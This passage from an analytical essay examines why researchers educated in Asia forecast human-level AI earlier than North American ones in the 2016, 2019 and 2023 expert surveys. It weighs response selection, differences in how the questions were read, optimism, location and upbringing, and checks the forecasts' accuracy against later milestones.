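The regional gap could come from differences in who replied, even if Asian and North American researchers held the same range of views. For example, Asian researchers with short timelines and North American researchers with long ones might have been the most willing to take part.

Researchers who had studied in Asia made up similar shares of respondents (30.5%) and non-respondents (34.3%), but respondents within each regional group may still have been unrepresentative of those invited. The shares imply response rates of only about 20% among invited researchers who had studied in Asia and about 24% among those who had studied in North America.

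However, the selection would have to be strong. If log forecasts follow the same normal distribution in both regions, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 3.5, as in the 2016 regression, selection alone could produce the observed gap only if a North American whose forecast was 3.5 times a colleague's was about 1.5 times as likely to reply. In Asia, the person with the longer forecast would have to be about a third less likely to reply. It is hard to see why timelines would affect replies so much, and in opposite directions, when the invitation did not mention the topic. Similar selection would also have had to recur in later surveys.

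This is less of a worry for the 2016 survey, which recruited by email, than for surveys that spread through social networks. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, drew 58% of its respondents from the United States and 8% from Asia and the Pacific, while the shares among members of the field's main professional association were 35% and 26%. Its organizers suspected that recruiting through Twitter and their own contacts largely caused the mismatch. The few Asian researchers who hear of a survey that way may also be unusually close to American colleagues, which could hide a regional difference or create one.

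In 2023, researchers in some countries could only direct their payment to charity, which may also have affected who replied there. This cannot explain the regional gap in 2016, before that survey took place.

### Reading the question and stating probabilities

Perhaps the two groups agreed about AI but understood the question differently. One reader may take "every task" to mean typical work, while another thinks of the hardest task imaginable and so gives a later date. Some people may also overlook the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues suggest this kind of misreading as one reason why forecasts for full automation are so much later than those for HLMI, but they do not apply the idea to regions.

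If the gap arose because respondents in different regions interpreted the questions differently, it should be smaller for concrete questions. The near-agreement on truck drivers fits this explanation, but the twofold gap for retail salespeople does not, since that job is just as concrete.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues tied their definition to the tasks in O\*NET, a standard database of what workers in each occupation do, so respondents had less to interpret. The gap between North America and Asia was smaller than in 2016, as this explanation predicts, but the change could be due to chance. The gap also did not clearly widen again when the survey team returned to the original definition in 2023.

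The groups might instead differ in how they put beliefs into numbers. In the fixed-years framing, someone who tends to state high probabilities will seem to expect HLMI early, but this habit has much less effect in the fixed-probabilities framing. If so, the regional gap should be larger in the fixed-years half of the sample.

The published 2016 regression cannot show whether framing affected the regions differently, because it assumes that framing has the same effect in every region. Splitting the sample by region and framing would not help much. According to the journal version, Grace and colleagues had HLMI forecasts from 68 Asian and 64 North American respondents, or about 33 people per region in each framing. With groups that small, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference between framings. The 2023 sample is large enough for a useful test.

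A general habit of giving early dates for everything seems unlikely to explain the gap. Such a habit would make people with early HLMI forecasts give early dates for other achievements too. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent about three narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. They found no detectable relationship between a person's milestone dates and their HLMI date (p = 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the test). The test pooled all respondents, so it does not rule out a habit specific to one region, but a strong habit should have produced some relationship even in the pooled data.

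### Optimism about AI

Asian respondents might expect HLMI sooner because they are more hopeful about technology. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The table gives the median probability for each, so the rows may not add up to 100%.

| Undergraduate region | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
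|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Asian respondents were somewhat more hopeful on this question. But when the team asked directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the Asian median was 10%, against 5% for both North America and Europe. Greater optimism alone would not explain higher estimates for both extremely good outcomes and extinction. Asian respondents may instead expect AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad, which would be consistent with their shorter timelines.

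These differences are also less striking than they look. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the link between expected outcomes and timelines more directly with the 2019 data. They scored each person's expected outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good) and included the score in their full regression. Its coefficient was −0.028, so people who expected better outcomes gave almost the same dates as everyone else. The gap between Asia and North America remained after this adjustment.

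That evidence concerns hope about the *consequences* of AI. Asian respondents could still be more optimistic about the *speed* of progress, but this nearly restates that they gave earlier dates. It would explain the gap only if combined with a reason for their optimism.

### Upbringing, education and current location

Undergraduate region is a proxy for at least three things: where respondents grew up, where they were educated and, for those who stayed in the region, where they work now. Each could affect a forecast, and the proxy measures some of them more accurately than others.

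Undergraduate region directly measures part of respondents' education, but as a proxy for where they grew up it has errors of up to 20%, which become important if childhood surroundings explain the gap. If 20% of the North American group had grown up in Asia and shared the Asian group's views, and nobody was misclassified the other way, the true gap in 2016 would be about 3.7-fold rather than the observed 2.9-fold.

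The proxy is worst at measuring current location. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024, using the list of authors compiled for the 2023 timelines survey. About 49% came from Asia, but only 18% lived there. Even if everyone living in Asia was from Asia, at least 63% of those from Asia lived elsewhere.

This makes where researchers live an unlikely main cause of the gap. Suppose that only location mattered, that the 2024 figures also held for the earlier surveys, and that researchers who had left Asia forecast like North Americans. The whole gap would then have to come from the members of the Asian group who still lived in Asia, at most 37% of the group. To produce the 2.2-fold average gap from 2016 and 2019, researchers living in Asia would need timelines eight or nine times shorter than those of researchers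 in North America. The required difference would be somewhat smaller, but still very large, if many of those who left had moved to Europe, where timelines were shorter than in North America.

Interviews with researchers are also evidence against a simple effect of location. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in transforming the world. A PhD student contrasted European scepticism with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". If these local attitudes had determined the 2016 forecasts, North American researchers might have been expected to give the earliest dates, but they gave the latest. However, the interviews took place about a decade after the survey and were about runaway progress, not HLMI.

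Early experience is a more plausible source of the gap. People who grew up during China's rapid economic growth, for instance, may have learned to expect fast technological change. If so, respondents from Japan, where growth had been slow since the early 1990s, should have given later dates than those from China. The 2016 sample is too small to check this, because 36 of the 68 Asian respondents had studied in China, 20 in India and only 12 elsewhere in Asia. The much larger 2023 sample might allow the comparison.

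AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol could also have influenced the 2016 answers. Google DeepMind's program won the match in Seoul in March 2016, less than two months before the survey opened. Go is most popular in East Asia, so the match may have made a deeper impression on people from there. But a temporary reaction should have faded, and the gap was still present in 2019 and 2023.

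Researchers could use existing 2019 survey data to separate the effect of education from that of current location. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which analyzes answers about immigration from the same survey, reports that the 524 respondents lived in 27 countries, most of them in North America or Western Europe. Residence was missing for only 72 people. Zhang and colleagues did not include residence in their timeline regressions. Adding it would let researchers compare Asian-educated respondents who had stayed in Asia with those who had moved to North America. Similar forecasts from both groups would suggest that background matters more than current location, although emigrants may have differed from those who stayed even before they left.

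### Whether Asian respondents judged AI better

Asian respondents may have understood the technology better. In 2016 they gave 2046 as the date for HLMI, close to the 2047 given by the whole 2023 sample, so it can look as though other researchers later came to agree with them.

But 2047 is only another forecast, and a group that gave early dates because it had misread the question would have matched it equally well. Asian respondents' views had probably changed too. The 11-year gap implies that their 2023 date was between 2036 and 2047, so by then they may have thought their 2016 date was too late.

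Which region's 2016 forecasts look more accurate also depends on the question and the later survey used for comparison. For full automation of labor, the 2016 forecasts were about 2120 for Asian respondents and 2185 for North American ones. The whole sample's forecast was 2164 in the 2022 survey, closer to the North American date, and 2116 in the 2023 survey, closer to the Asian one.

The narrower milestones are the best place to start checking the forecasts' accuracy against events. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestone forecasts from 2016 with what had happened and concluded that on the whole they were "just right". Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones achieved by the start of 2022, compared with 3.9 expected from the 2016 forecasts, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither comparison separates the forecasts by region.

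Scoring forecasters only on milestones that have already happened favors those who gave the earliest dates. AI beat top human players at poker in 2019, about two years before the group's 50% date, and passed the Atari benchmark in 2020, more than 13 years early. A fair score must also count predicted achievements that did not happen. Even then, a good record on milestones might be weak evidence of accuracy on HLMI, because the two kinds of forecast were unrelated in 2019.

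The regional difference in the retail forecasts can be tested around now. Asian respondents gave a 50% chance that automating the work of retail salespeople would be feasible by 2026, while North American respondents gave the same chance by 2036. The truck driver forecasts are no help in comparing the groups, because the Asian 50% date was also in 2026 and the North American date was almost the same. The forecasts were about feasibility, so the number of people still working in shops would not show which group was more accurate.

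Even a clear answer on whether retail work had become automatable would be weak evidence for either region's forecast. Suppose the North American curve gave a 30% chance of this happening by 2026 and the Asian curve gave 50%. If it had happened by then, the evidence would favor the Asian forecast by only 5 to 3, and if it had not, the North American forecast by 7 to 5.
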